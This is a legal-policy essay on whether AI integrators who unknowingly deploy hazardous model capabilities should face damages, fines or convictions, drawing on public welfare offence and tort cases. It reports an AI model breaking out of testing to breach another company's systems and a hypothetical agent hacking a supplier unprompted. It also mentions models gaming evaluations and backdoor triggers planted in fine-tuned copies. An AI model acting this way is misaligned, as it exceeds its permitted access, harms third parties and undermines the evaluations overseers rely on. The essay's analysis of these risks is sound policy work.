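# Should ignorance excuse integrators who unknowingly deploy hazardous AI capabilities?

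## Who integrators are, and what it means for them not to know

An integrator is a firm that builds someone else's AI model into its own product or service. This is common. Gabison and Xian's *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a market for AI agents (software that plans a task and carries it out with little supervision) in which sellers largely use outside providers' models or adapt open-source ones. LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.

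An integrator therefore sells abilities that it did not create and may not have noticed, and some of them can do serious harm. When they do, the firm will often say, truthfully, that it did not know about them. People disagree about whether this should spare the firm from paying damages or from punishment. Some would make it liable whatever it knew, some only if it knew or should have known, and some only if it knew. Others would put most of the burden on the organisation that trained the model.

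### The supply chain

A developer is the organisation that trains a model and releases it. Some developers keep the model on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and alter the "open-weight" model. Another firm may fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it does one job better. The integrator connects the model to tools, data and an interface and sells the result. The deployer is the business that puts the product to work, and the user is the person who gives it instructions. The product may also injure a third party who signed nothing and may never have heard of it.

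Writers use these terms differently. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, separate "model adapters", who fine-tune models, from integrators, who put models into applications. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model to a particular use, which covers much of what integrators do. One company often does several of these jobs.

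Real supply chains are also more complicated than the sketch. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They call the result a network because companies hold several roles at once and some supply relationships are circular. Only 4,520 of the organisations have three or more entries, so more than half appear just once or twice. Small integrators are probably common among those, and many more must be missing, since the searches started from the big providers and private deals leave no public trace. A regulator therefore could not use the map to list every firm that has built something on a given model.

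Developers, integrators and users each know different things. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limits and typical failures but not how people will use them. Integrators adapt the model for the setting where harm happens, and they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users know their own purposes best but may not know about faults that a developer or integrator has already found. Fine-tuning widens the gap between developer and integrator. Wang and colleagues note that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer may not know how or why the firm is doing so.

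### Hazardous capabilities and a worked case

A hazardous capability is an ability of an AI system that can seriously harm third parties, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. An integrator can easily miss such an ability, partly because it tends to come with one the integrator wants. A model that is good at repairing software is usually also good at finding flaws in it. The ability also depends on the whole system. A model that only produces text can describe an attack, but with a browser and permission to run code, it can carry one out.

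Developers are often unsure whether their own models are dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Any liability rule based on "knowledge" has to specify how to treat a company that does not know a danger exists but knows it cannot exclude it.

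A hypothetical firm of 20 people sells an agent for IT maintenance that installs updates, reads logs and repairs faults on customers' machines. The firm built the agent on an open-weight model and gave it web browsing and code execution. The firm does not know that the model can exploit software flaws. The agent traces a customer's fault to a system that belongs to one of the customer's suppliers. Without being told to, it finds a flaw in that system, breaks in and causes $5 million of damage.

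Something similar has happened at a developer. *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model exploited a software vulnerability during testing and, without human direction, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the capabilities of two models at the time, according to *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (ABC News, 2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says California's case against OpenAI is now testing how far laws written for human conduct can deal with breaches by a company's models and agents. OpenAI had trained the models itself. The 20-person firm had neither trained its model nor tested its capabilities, so its plea of ignorance is much more believable, but the supplier's loss is just as large.

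### Seven ways of not knowing

The firm could have arrived at its ignorance by quite different routes.

Perhaps the developer knew, because its testers had watched the model write working attacks, but left this out of the documents it published with the weights. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason for knowledge to stay with one party in the supply chain.

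Neither the integrator nor the developer may know that a model has a hazardous capability. The developer may have tested for hacking ability in good faith without detecting it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The danger may also have arisen only when the integrator added something to the model. On its own, the model could explain a flaw but not act on it. The firm then gave it a browser, a place to run code and permission to work unattended overnight. Reed and colleagues count this among the main reasons for ignorance, because the risk comes from the interaction of parts that different companies supplied and may not appear until the system is in use. Developers cannot easily test for it, since they do not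 know what integrators will add.

Someone may have planted the ability deliberately. For example, a stranger could train a copy of a popular model to attack neighbouring systems whenever a certain phrase appears in a log file, then upload it as an ordinary fine-tuned version. The firm might pick that copy because it scores well on IT tasks. In this case there is a culprit, though the supplier may never find him.

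Sometimes the firm never looked. It checked that the agent could install updates and shipped it, without running it on a test network or reading what other people had written about the model. A fish company was in much the same position in an earlier case that Justice Dickson recalled in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), a leading judgment on regulatory offences. The company knew it had more than 60,000 pounds of lobster on its premises but did not know that some of them were under the legal size. The judges in that case did not accept the staff's failure to find out as a defence.

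A firm can also suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. For example, an engineer might see the agent scanning machines it has no reason to access, and the founder might tell her to switch off logging until after the launch. A commentary on Mondaq describes a similar US patent case, in which a manufacturer that had copied a competitor's patented deep fryer hired an attorney to check whether it was free to sell its own, but did not tell the attorney about the copying.

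Finally, the firm may know the facts but be wrong about the law. For example, it may have seen the agent exploit a flaw during testing but believe it can sell the product anyway because the model's licence disclaims all liability. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal statute that many US states have drawn on, such a mistake generally does not help the defendant, because an offence does not require knowing that the conduct is illegal unless it is defined that way.

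### Damages, fines and convictions

Three different things can happen to the firm, and an excuse that is sensible for one of them may be senseless for another.

Damages are money that the firm pays the supplier for the supplier's $5 million loss. The supplier brings the claim and must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard lawyers call the balance of probabilities. If a court refuses damages, the supplier bears the loss, though it did not know about the hazard either.

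A regulatory fine goes to the state. A regulator or prosecutor seeks it, up to a limit set by statute. If the statute forbids the release itself, the firm may owe the fine even if nobody lost money.

A criminal conviction normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. It marks the firm, or sometimes its managers, as wrongdoers, and managers can go to prison. Excusing the firm from conviction moves no loss onto the supplier, so ignorance is a stronger defence to conviction than to damages.

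Fines and convictions are hard to separate in practice. The pollution statute in the Sault Ste. Marie case allowed a fine of up to $5,000 for a first conviction, and a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both for later ones. The Supreme Court of Canada described such offences as "in substance of a civil nature" but rejected the argument that they carry no stigma, because the accused still goes through a trial and bears the disgrace of conviction.

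### The ladder of standards

Rules differ in how much the accuser must prove about the firm's state of mind or its care, and they can be ranked from hardest to easiest for the accuser.

The most demanding standard is actual knowledge, which requires the accuser to prove that the firm was aware of the danger. Whether it was aware depends on how specifically the danger is defined. Almost everybody in the trade knows that some models can hack. Fewer people know that a given model can, and perhaps nobody foresaw that a given agent would attack a given supplier. A firm could honestly deny knowing the last two but have to admit knowing the first. The *Model Penal Code* defines knowledge a little more loosely than the everyday word suggests. Being aware of a high probability that a fact exists is enough, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist.

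According to the Mondaq commentary, the US Supreme Court held in the deep-fryer case that wilful blindness has two requirements. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A founder might be fairly sure that the agent can break into other systems and carry on without asking anyone or hiding anything. She would have knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*, but she would not be wilfully blind under the Supreme Court's test, because she took no step to stay ignorant.

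Recklessness and negligence are the next two lower levels of fault. In a passage that the law firm Day Pitney quotes, the same court described a reckless defendant as one who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one as someone who should have known of a similar risk but did not. The accuser has to prove either one, and for negligence must show what a reasonable firm would have done and that this firm fell short of it. The Supreme Court of Canada excludes negligence from true crimes, so someone who fails to make the inquiries a prudent person would make is innocent under criminal law.

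Negligence is the ordinary standard in a claim for damages, and the argument tends to be about what the firm could have foreseen. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took the view that a developer or deployer would very likely be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. On that view, it would not be enough for a firm to say it did not know. It would have to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to break into someone else's computers, and that has been hard to argue since July 2026.

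Strict liability with a due diligence defence is a step below negligence. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's version, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did the prohibited act, but need not prove anything about its state of mind. The defendant can then avoid liability by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent. Justice Dickson shifted the burden because usually only the defendant has the means of proving what it did to avoid the breach. A company's defence depends on the care taken by the people who direct it, who in a firm of 20 are probably the founders.

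Absolute liability is the bottom rung. The prosecution proves the act and that is the end of the matter, however careful the defendant was.

The two lowest rungs are categories of offence, and their names mean something slightly different in a claim for damages, where strict liability usually comes without a due diligence defence. Gabison and Xian explain that under strict product liability courts do not consider how careful the manufacturer was, although the claimant must still show a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. For design defects, courts may compare the product with alternative designs, which makes the inquiry more like one into negligence. Harm from a service usually leads to a negligence inquiry, and software has features of both a product and a service. The supplier in the example may therefore first have to argue about which rung it is on.

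The answers below apply each standard to the 20-person firm and assume a rule against releasing an agent that breaks into other people's systems.

| Why the firm did not know | Actual knowledge | Wilful blindness | Recklessness | Negligence | Strict liability with due diligence defence | Absolute liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer knew and did not say | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable only if ordinary checks would have revealed it | Liable unless it proves reasonable care | Liable |
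| Nobody knew | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable unless it proves reasonable care | Liable |
| Danger arose from tools, data or autonomy the firm added | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if it saw a serious risk and went ahead | Probably liable | Probably liable | Liable |
| Somebody planted the ability | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable only if careless about the source | Liable unless it proves it checked the source properly | Liable |
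| Firm never looked | Not liable | Not liable | Liable only if aware of a serious risk | Liable if a reasonable firm would have looked and found it | Liable if a reasonable firm would have looked | Liable |
| Firm suspected and avoided looking | Possibly liable | Liable if it thought the danger highly probable | Liable if the suspected risk was substantial | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Firm knew the facts but not the law | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

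The first two columns are nearly empty because neither standard applies until a firm is close to knowing the truth. A founder who never thinks about hacking is safer from liability under these standards than one who worries about it and investigates, which is an awkward result for a rule about dangerous products.

Most of the uncertain answers are in the negligence and due diligence columns. Both depend on whether the firm took reasonable care, but they differ in who has to prove it. This matters a great deal to a small firm, which may have tested its agent sensibly but kept no record. Under negligence, the supplier has to find the gap in the firm's testing from outside the firm. If the same facts give rise to an offence with a due diligence defence, missing records can be enough to convict the firm.

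The rows can also overlap. Suppose that the firm carelessly never tested its agent, but no test available at the time would have revealed the ability. The supplier would probably lose a negligence claim, because it must normally show that the firm's lack of care caused the loss. The firm is worse off under a due diligence defence, because it has to prove that it took all reasonable care, and it took none.

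## Offences that need no guilty knowledge

Since the middle of the nineteenth century, legislatures have created crimes that a trader can commit without knowing it, mostly about food, drink, drugs and dangerous goods. Lawyers call them public welfare offences. They require little or no *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that most crimes require. Singer (1989) called the label misleading at best, because every crime concerns the public welfare, but lawyers still use it. Anyone who wants to punish integrators regardless of what they knew will probably start from the cases on these offences. Those cases concern only punishment, not the damages that the 20-person firm might owe the supplier.

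### From taverns to warehouses

The first defendants in these cases were small traders. In 1846 English judges upheld a £200 penalty against a dealer who had bought adulterated tobacco believing it to be genuine. Three years later a Connecticut court held that a tavern-keeper committed an offence by selling liquor to a habitual drunkard, even if he did not know the man was one. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court treated that ruling as the start of the American movement toward such offences. Massachusetts was next. In 1861 a court there convicted a liquor seller without proof that he knew the drink was intoxicating, according to Holt's Harvard paper on the subject. Judges in the state took the same view of adulterated milk a few years later.

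In the English case of *Callow v Tillstone* (1900), a butcher asked a vet to examine the carcass of a heifer that had eaten poisonous yew leaves. The vet wrongly certified that the meat was sound, and magistrates convicted the butcher of exposing unsound meat for sale even though he had believed the vet. They also convicted the vet of aiding the offence, but the High Court quashed that conviction because the vet had only been careless, and nobody can aid a crime without knowing the facts that make it one. If a legislature copied this rule for AI, an integrator that trusted a developer's mistaken safety report would be guilty, but a developer that had only been careless would not be, unless the statute covered developers separately.

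The doctrine entered American federal law through the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Balint* (1922). Prosecutors had charged the defendants with selling derivatives of opium and coca without the official order form. The defendants objected that the indictment did not allege that they knew what the drugs were. Chief Justice Taft held that it did not need to, because Congress meant every dealer to find out "at his peril" whether the Act covered his goods. Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and chose to protect the buyers. Taft thought Congress was probably also influenced by the sellers' opportunity to find out what they were selling and the difficulty of proving what they knew.

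In *Public Welfare Offenses* (1933), the law professor Francis Bowes Sayre sorted offences that required no *mens rea*, or guilty mind, into eight groups, from illegal liquor sales and impure food to traffic violations. He proposed distinguishing them from ordinary crimes by the character of the offence and the size of the penalty. In his view, a rule that regulates a trade need not require *mens rea*, but a crime meant to single out wrongdoers, or one that carries a prison sentence, ordinarily must.

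The defendant that most resembles an integrator is Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them and shipped them under its own label. The government prosecuted the company and its president, Dotterweich, for shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted the president. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that everyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment had committed the offence, even if unaware of any wrongdoing. Justice Murphy, dissenting, objected that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew about the drugs or took part in shipping them.

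This became the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which managers can be personally guilty of a company's public welfare offence because they had the authority to prevent it. *United States v. Park* (1975) applied it to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 shops, 16 warehouses and about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about signs of rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found the same problem in Baltimore, and when they returned in March 1972 some of the food was still contaminated. Park said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

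The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that an officer with authority over such matters has a duty to look for violations and correct them, and above all to set up measures that prevent them. Park's delegation might have seemed reasonable on its own, but the 1970 letter had warned him that his system was not working, and largely the same people ran sanitation in both cities. The founder of a 20-person firm would find it even harder to argue that someone else was handling the matter.

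### Why convict someone who did not know?

Justice Jackson gave the fullest justification for such offences in *Morissette*. He argued first that industry had surrounded people with powerful machines, fast traffic and crowded housing, and that widely distributed goods could spread harm just as widely. Frankfurter similarly described the public in *Dotterweich* as largely unable to protect itself. The supplier in the running example was in that position, since it never bought the agent and could not have inspected it. If the firm had sold the same agent to 400 customers, each customer's suppliers would have faced the same risk. Jackson added that the injury is the same whatever the violator intended, and that many of these offences create only a danger, so whether anyone gets hurt is partly luck. On that reasoning, the firm commits its offence when it releases the agent, although people learn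 of it only through the break-in.

Supporters of the doctrine rely on the defendant's position, so they do not need to show that he was wicked. Jackson wrote that the accused can usually prevent the violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect of someone who took on the job. The 20-person firm chose the model, gave the agent a browser and permission to run code, and let it reach machines outside the customer's own network. It could have decided any of these things differently without knowing that the model could hack. But a rule based on what sellers can usually do will sometimes convict one who did everything he could, as the butcher's case shows. Supporters accept these convictions. If integrators as a class could rarely do anything about hidden abilities, such convictions would be much more common and the argument would lose most of its force.

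In *United States v. Greenbaum* (1943), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found it justifiable to drop *mens rea* where an offence can cause widespread injury and having to prove guilty knowledge would make enforcement difficult or impossible. A public welfare offence also removes the advantage a knowledge standard gives founders who never investigate.

I find this the weakest of the arguments when it comes to software.

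Jackson noticed that the reasoning can be circular, since requiring proof of intent would "obstruct" any statute whose purpose was to convict without it. Juries can also infer knowledge from circumstances, and a software company leaves more evidence than a milk seller did in 1864, including messages, test runs and version histories. The exception is a firm that chooses not to keep these records, like the one whose founder had her engineer switch off logging.

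The remaining arguments are about how much a conviction harms the defendant. Penalties for these offences have mostly been small. When Judge Cardozo upheld fines for unintended breaches of New York's labour law in 1918, he stressed that they were moderate and left open whether the state could imprison anyone on the same basis. Park paid $250 in total. Jackson thought that conviction did little damage to a reputation, and Larkin (2016), in *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable*, agrees that the public sees such offences much as it sees traffic tickets. But Larkin, a critic of the doctrine who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that people tolerate these crimes because the sanction resembles a tax, so their tolerance does not justify prison.

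Some of these offences have carried heavier penalties than the theory suggests. The narcotics offence in *Balint* carried up to five years. Larkin describes how Congress first made strict liability environmental crimes misdemeanours and later raised them to felonies. He suspects that legislatures often choose criminal penalties to save money, because the police are already on the payroll and new inspectors would have to be hired.

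The more hazardous an AI capability is, the stronger the case for convicting without proof of knowledge, but the more pressure legislators will feel to attach long sentences. With long sentences, the offence would lose the light penalty that made it tolerable to convict a blameless person, which many philosophers think is unjust however light the penalty. The doctrine therefore supports a modest fine on the 20-person firm much better than a prison sentence for its founder. Even a fine might carry serious stigma, since a company that sells access to other firms' computers may lose its customers after a conviction for releasing an agent that broke into one.

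Brickey (1982) defends the strict standard for corporate officers partly by arguing that enforcement agencies soften it in practice. Frankfurter also relied on the good sense of prosecutors. This discretion offers some reassurance to officers of a food chain whose regulator writes letters before it prosecutes. It is less useful to a small firm trying to work out in advance what it must do, especially in a new field with no pattern of enforcement yet.

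### What the prosecution must still prove

When a criminal statute is silent about the defendant's state of mind, American judges normally presume that some *mens rea* is necessary. Harry Blackmun, then an appeals judge, listed five considerations in 1960 that can defeat the presumption, and the textbook chapter *General Principles* repeats them:

- the crime does not come from the common law, the body of rules that judges built up case by case;
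- a need to prove *mens rea* would undermine an evident legislative policy;
- the standard is reasonable and people can properly be expected to meet it;
- the penalty is small;
- conviction does not badly damage the defendant's reputation.

H2O's *Public Welfare Offenses (Sayre)*, a page in an open legal casebook, lists nearly the same features of these offences that later commentators identified. *General Principles* warns that federal judges apply such factors inconsistently, so a firm cannot safely judge its liability by counting how many apply to it.

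The common-law factor could decide the 20-person firm's case. In 1948 Morissette, a Michigan scrap collector, took three tons of rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge refused to let the jury consider this. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction because intent had always mattered in theft, an ancient crime, and Congress had not changed that by leaving intent out of the statute. Breaking into a computer is more like burglary than selling bad milk, so prosecutors who charged the firm with intrusion would probably have to prove a guilty mind. If they charged it under a new offence of releasing an unsafe agent, the case would look much more like food law, even though the agent had done the same thing.

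Even in a public welfare case, prosecutors usually have to prove something about what the defendant knew. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp* (1971), a company had shipped sulphuric and hydrofluosilicic acid without marking the papers "Corrosive Liquid". The statute applied to anyone who "knowingly" violated the labelling regulation. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the company knew what it was shipping, but not that it knew of the regulation, because anyone who knowingly handles such dangerous products must expect rules about them. The Court added that the Act would not cover a person who honestly thought he was shipping distilled water.

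Justice Douglas did not extend the presumption to every regulated product, and said that pencils, dental floss and paper clips might be different. Justice Stewart, dissenting, worried about the casual shipper who sends a single regulated item in a lifetime and naturally leaves the paperwork to the carrier. He thought the ruling would hardly affect regular shippers, since juries could easily infer that they knew the rules of their own trade. An integrator is like a regular shipper, so a plea that it had never heard of the regulation would fail. It would do better to plead that it did not know the product was hazardous, like a shipper who mistakes acid for water.

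In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a defendant must know about the item he possesses. Police had found an AR-15 rifle in Staples's home. An AR-15 normally fires one shot for each pull of the trigger, but somebody had filed away a metal stop on this one and fitted parts from the military M-16 so that it could fire continuously. The law therefore treated it as a machine gun, and possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial judge told the jury that Staples needed to know only that he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated, and the jury convicted him.

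The Court reversed, holding that the government had to prove the defendant knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun. Justice Thomas reasoned that guns are dangerous but also commonplace, and that about half of American homes had one. Without proof of such knowledge, an owner who inherited a converted rifle and left it untouched in the attic could face prison for a feature he could not see. Thomas also noted that "strict liability" is a misnomer for American public welfare offences, since the defendant must at least know that he is dealing with something dangerous. These offences therefore require slightly more than absolute liability does, but once the defendant has that knowledge, reasonable care is no defence.

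*Park* left one further defence. An officer can argue that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation, because the Act does not require what is objectively impossible. He has to produce some evidence of this, after which the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. Justice Stewart, again in dissent, thought the majority was describing negligence. He accepted that standard but objected that the trial judge had not explained it to the jury. The Canadian due diligence defence is more generous, because reasonable care is enough.

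The powerless defence would probably do little for the 20-person firm. Even if no test available at the time could have revealed the agent's ability to break into other systems, the founder could have prevented the harm, for instance by blocking the agent from every machine the customer did not own. A court that looked only at her power to prevent the harm would convict her for failing to guard against a danger she could not have detected.

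### A grenade, a converted rifle or bad meat?

These cases give a prosecutor and a defence lawyer three comparisons to fight over.

In *United States v. Freed* (1971), which *Staples* discusses at length, the government did not have to prove that Freed knew his hand grenades were unregistered, because nobody would be surprised to learn that having them is not an innocent act. Ordinary companies use general-purpose models to answer emails, summarise contracts and mend code, so merely having one should not arouse suspicion. A model trained specifically to attack computers would be closer to a grenade. Even then, the firm could argue that it did not know its model could break into computers, whereas Freed knew he had grenades.

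Some integrators are in a position closer to that of an heir who doesn't know that an inherited rifle has been converted to automatic fire. An open-weight model with a planted ability looks the same as one without it, and so does a model whose developer found a dangerous skill and left it out of the documentation. But in *Staples*, Thomas was confident that the government could prove knowledge in genuine cases, partly because an owner who fires an automatic weapon learns at once what it is. An agent might install updates correctly for months before a situation leads it to break into a system. Using a model is therefore weaker evidence of knowing what it can do than firing a rifle is, which gives prosecutors a better argument for a strict rule than they had in *Staples*.

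A firm that created the danger by adding tools is more like somebody who fitted the M-16 parts himself. It knew what tools and freedom it had given the agent, but not what the model's skill would enable the agent to do with them. Under *Staples* the outcome would depend on how the statute defined the forbidden product. The firm knew every relevant feature if the definition listed parts, such as unrestricted network access and code execution, but none if it described an ability, such as exploiting software flaws without instruction.

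The offence of selling bad meat fits the firm's role best, because the firm is a seller. Alexi's *What is the difference between a criminal offence and a prohibition* quotes Justice Cartwright of the Supreme Court of Canada, who explained in *Beaver v. The Queen* (1957) that a butcher holds himself out as selling meat fit to eat. Cartwright contrasted that lawful and necessary trade with dealing in narcotics, which the state forbids altogether. The 20-person firm similarly offers its agent as fit to run on other people's machines. Like Buffalo Pharmacal, it puts its own label on something another company made.

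A warehouse manager can keep rats out without making the flour worse, but an integrator that removes a model's ability to find flaws may also remove its ability to repair them. A regulator cannot insist on a pure version of the product because none exists, so a sensible rule modelled on food law would have to govern what the agent can access and do.

American food and drug law also gave sellers a protection that the English butcher lacked. Under the 1938 Act, a seller who received goods in good faith was immune from the ordinary penalties if he held a signed guaranty from a supplier residing in the United States that the goods were neither adulterated nor misbranded. Dotterweich's company had no such guaranty for these shipments. Many integrators would be in the same position, because an anonymous uploader signs nothing, a foreign developer's guaranty would not qualify, and open-weight licences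 commonly disclaim liability.

Food is the most convincing of the three comparisons if the penalty is a moderate fine on a commercial seller, but the rifle is the most convincing if the offence is a felony with years in prison. The Court in *Staples* was troubled by severe punishment for innocent-looking conduct.

### Whether integrators are on notice

Under either comparison, much depends on whether the defendant had reason to expect that the product was dangerous enough to be regulated. If integrators are on notice, prosecutors have to prove only that the firm knew it was releasing an agent of the risky kind and that the agent did what the statute forbids. The firm's ignorance of the hacking ability would be irrelevant, whether the developer hid it, a stranger planted it or nobody had discovered it. The founder could also be personally guilty as a responsible officer. If integrators are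 not on notice, prosecutors have to prove that the firm knew its model could break into other systems. Most honest integrators would escape conviction, along with some careless ones, but a firm that deliberately avoided finding out could still be convicted.

According to *Staples*, neither danger nor regulation alone puts people on notice. Thomas gave the example of a car whose emissions rise above the legal limit between inspections without the owner's knowledge. He doubted that a court would read a statute silent on knowledge as sending that owner to prison. An integrator is in a similar position when a developer updates a hosted model and its abilities change between rounds of testing.

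Thomas also insisted that judges must identify the category of dangerous things, and may not leave jurors to decide case by case whether an item was dangerous enough. "General-purpose AI models" would be a poor category, because it would include a bakery's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. "Agents that can run code and reach outside networks unattended" is far narrower. A prosecutor could argue that everyone selling such agents has been on notice since the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 at the latest. The argument is much weaker against a firm that sold its agent two years earlier, so the law could treat the same product like a grenade or like a rifle depending on its release date.

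*Staples* was a deliberately narrow decision, and lower courts soon disagreed about its reach. In a Justice Department memorandum, *Application of Staples v. United States*, Keeney (1996) told federal prosecutors that the appeals courts were split on whether the decision covered every kind of weapon in the same Act. Since then the Supreme Court has leaned further towards requiring knowledge. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a man whose student visa had ended fired guns at a shooting range, and the Court held that the government had to prove he knew he belonged to a group barred from having them. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned doctors convicted over opioid prescriptions, and the Court held that prosecutors had to prove a doctor knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorised.

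Both statutes contained the word "knowingly" and carried long prison terms, so neither decision overturned *Balint* or *Park*. But they make it less likely that American judges would find a no-knowledge offence in a statute that did not clearly create one. Thomas noted in *Staples* that Congress remained free to remove the knowledge requirement expressly. Legislators who want to convict integrators that knew nothing of the hazard would be wise to do that and to limit the penalty to a fine.

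## The case for making integrators pay whatever they knew

In a claim for damages, either the firm or the supplier has to bear the $5 million loss. Neither knew that the model could break into computers, but only the firm chose the model and deployed it on a network. Supporters of strict civil liability think the firm should therefore bear the loss, and that a court can hold it liable without finding it dishonest or careless.

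American tort law, the law on compensation for harm outside contract, has three ways to make integrators pay whatever they knew. Each disregards the firm's ignorance up to a point, but that point differs among the three.

### Dynamite, tigers and dogs

Some activities stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out, and lawyers call these abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the standard examples of a blaster whose rubble hits somebody nearby and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off somebody's hand. Both must pay even if they took reasonable precautions. Courts rarely add new activities to this category. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists the factors they consider: how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, whether the activity is valuable on balance,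 and whether it is common in the community.

A tiger's owner cannot escape liability by saying he thought the animal was tame. Ignorance can still matter, though, because the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, requires the activity to create a foreseeable risk. That test concerns what people could have known about the activity in general, so it would not help a firm whose developer hid a danger that the industry already feared in such agents. It might help if nobody had reason to fear them.

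The rule is different for dogs and other domestic animals. Under the traditional common law, the owner is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the particular animal was unusually dangerous, although many American states have changed the rule for dog bites by statute. If a court compared the agent to a dog, strict liability would depend almost entirely on what the firm knew or had reason to know about the agent. The court would also have to decide whether harm done by other copies of the same model counts as a warning. The firm's own agent may have a clean record while another copy has broken into a hospital's computer systems. Two dogs of one breed can have very different tempers, but two copies of a model have identical weights, so the hospital break-in ought to be a strong warning about the other copies, at least if it was public and the copies had similar tools.

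Even if the comparison with the tiger succeeds, the supplier might not recover its money. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants courts or legislatures to apply this doctrine to advanced models, but concedes that judges have traditionally applied it to injuries and property damage, and that extending it to financial loss and data theft would be a stretch. If most of the $5 million is lost sales, the supplier's claim may fail for reasons unrelated to what the firm knew.

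### Parts that someone else made

Product liability looks like a better fit for integrators. A company that assembles and sells a finished product is generally liable for defects in the parts it bought, even defects it could not have detected. A car maker, for example, is liable to a driver injured by faulty brakes that another company made. In most states, injured bystanders can sue as well as buyers. On this view, the 20-person firm is like the car maker, and the model is like the brakes.

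Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that courts have been reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component strictly liable when another company builds it into a defective product, partly because the component maker could hardly insure against every possible use. So if the model was harmless until the firm gave it a browser and permission to work overnight, the developer could escape strict liability, leaving the firm as the only defendant facing it.

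The supplier would still have to show a defect, which is harder with a model than with brakes. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item that departs from its design. A planted ability might qualify, since the copy differs from what the original developer released, but a general hacking ability would not, because every copy has it. The supplier would then have to show a defect in the design or the warnings. In many states, that requires showing that the firm could have reduced a *foreseeable* risk, so what the firm could have known would still matter.

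Van der Merwe and his co-authors found few American decisions on whether software counts as a product, and most of those held that it does not unless it is part of a physical object. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does count software as a product.

### Answering for the agent's acts

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired them carefully and did not know what they were doing. Suppose the firm had sent a human technician to trace the customer's fault, and he had broken into the supplier's system to find it. The supplier could probably collect from the firm, because the technician was doing the firm's job, though in a way nobody had authorised. It seems strange that the supplier should get less because the firm used software instead.

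But vicarious liability presupposes that somebody committed a wrong, and software cannot legally be a defendant or a wrongdoer. A court would have to ask how it would judge a person who had done the same thing. That test works well enough for a break-in, but badly for mistakes no person would make, because there is no human standard to apply. Ramakrishnan argues that proposals to hold people vicariously liable for a model's "negligence" are really proposals for strict liability. That seems right, at least where nobody at the company did anything wrong, so those proposals need the same justification as strict liability.

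It is also unclear whether the agent works for the firm or the customer. It runs on the customer's machines and follows the customer's instructions, but the firm chose its abilities and permissions. When a company lends out a human worker, courts look at who controlled the work. Control is harder to establish when nobody was supervising the agent at the time.

### Why the firm and not the supplier

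The supplier never bought the agent, so it had no contract in which to demand a guarantee, and in court it has to prove its case largely from the firm's own records. *Let's think about lowering the burden of proof for liability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI make it hard for victims to prove fault. This is a good reason to make the firm prove that it was careful, but it does not obviously justify making the firm pay once it has done so.

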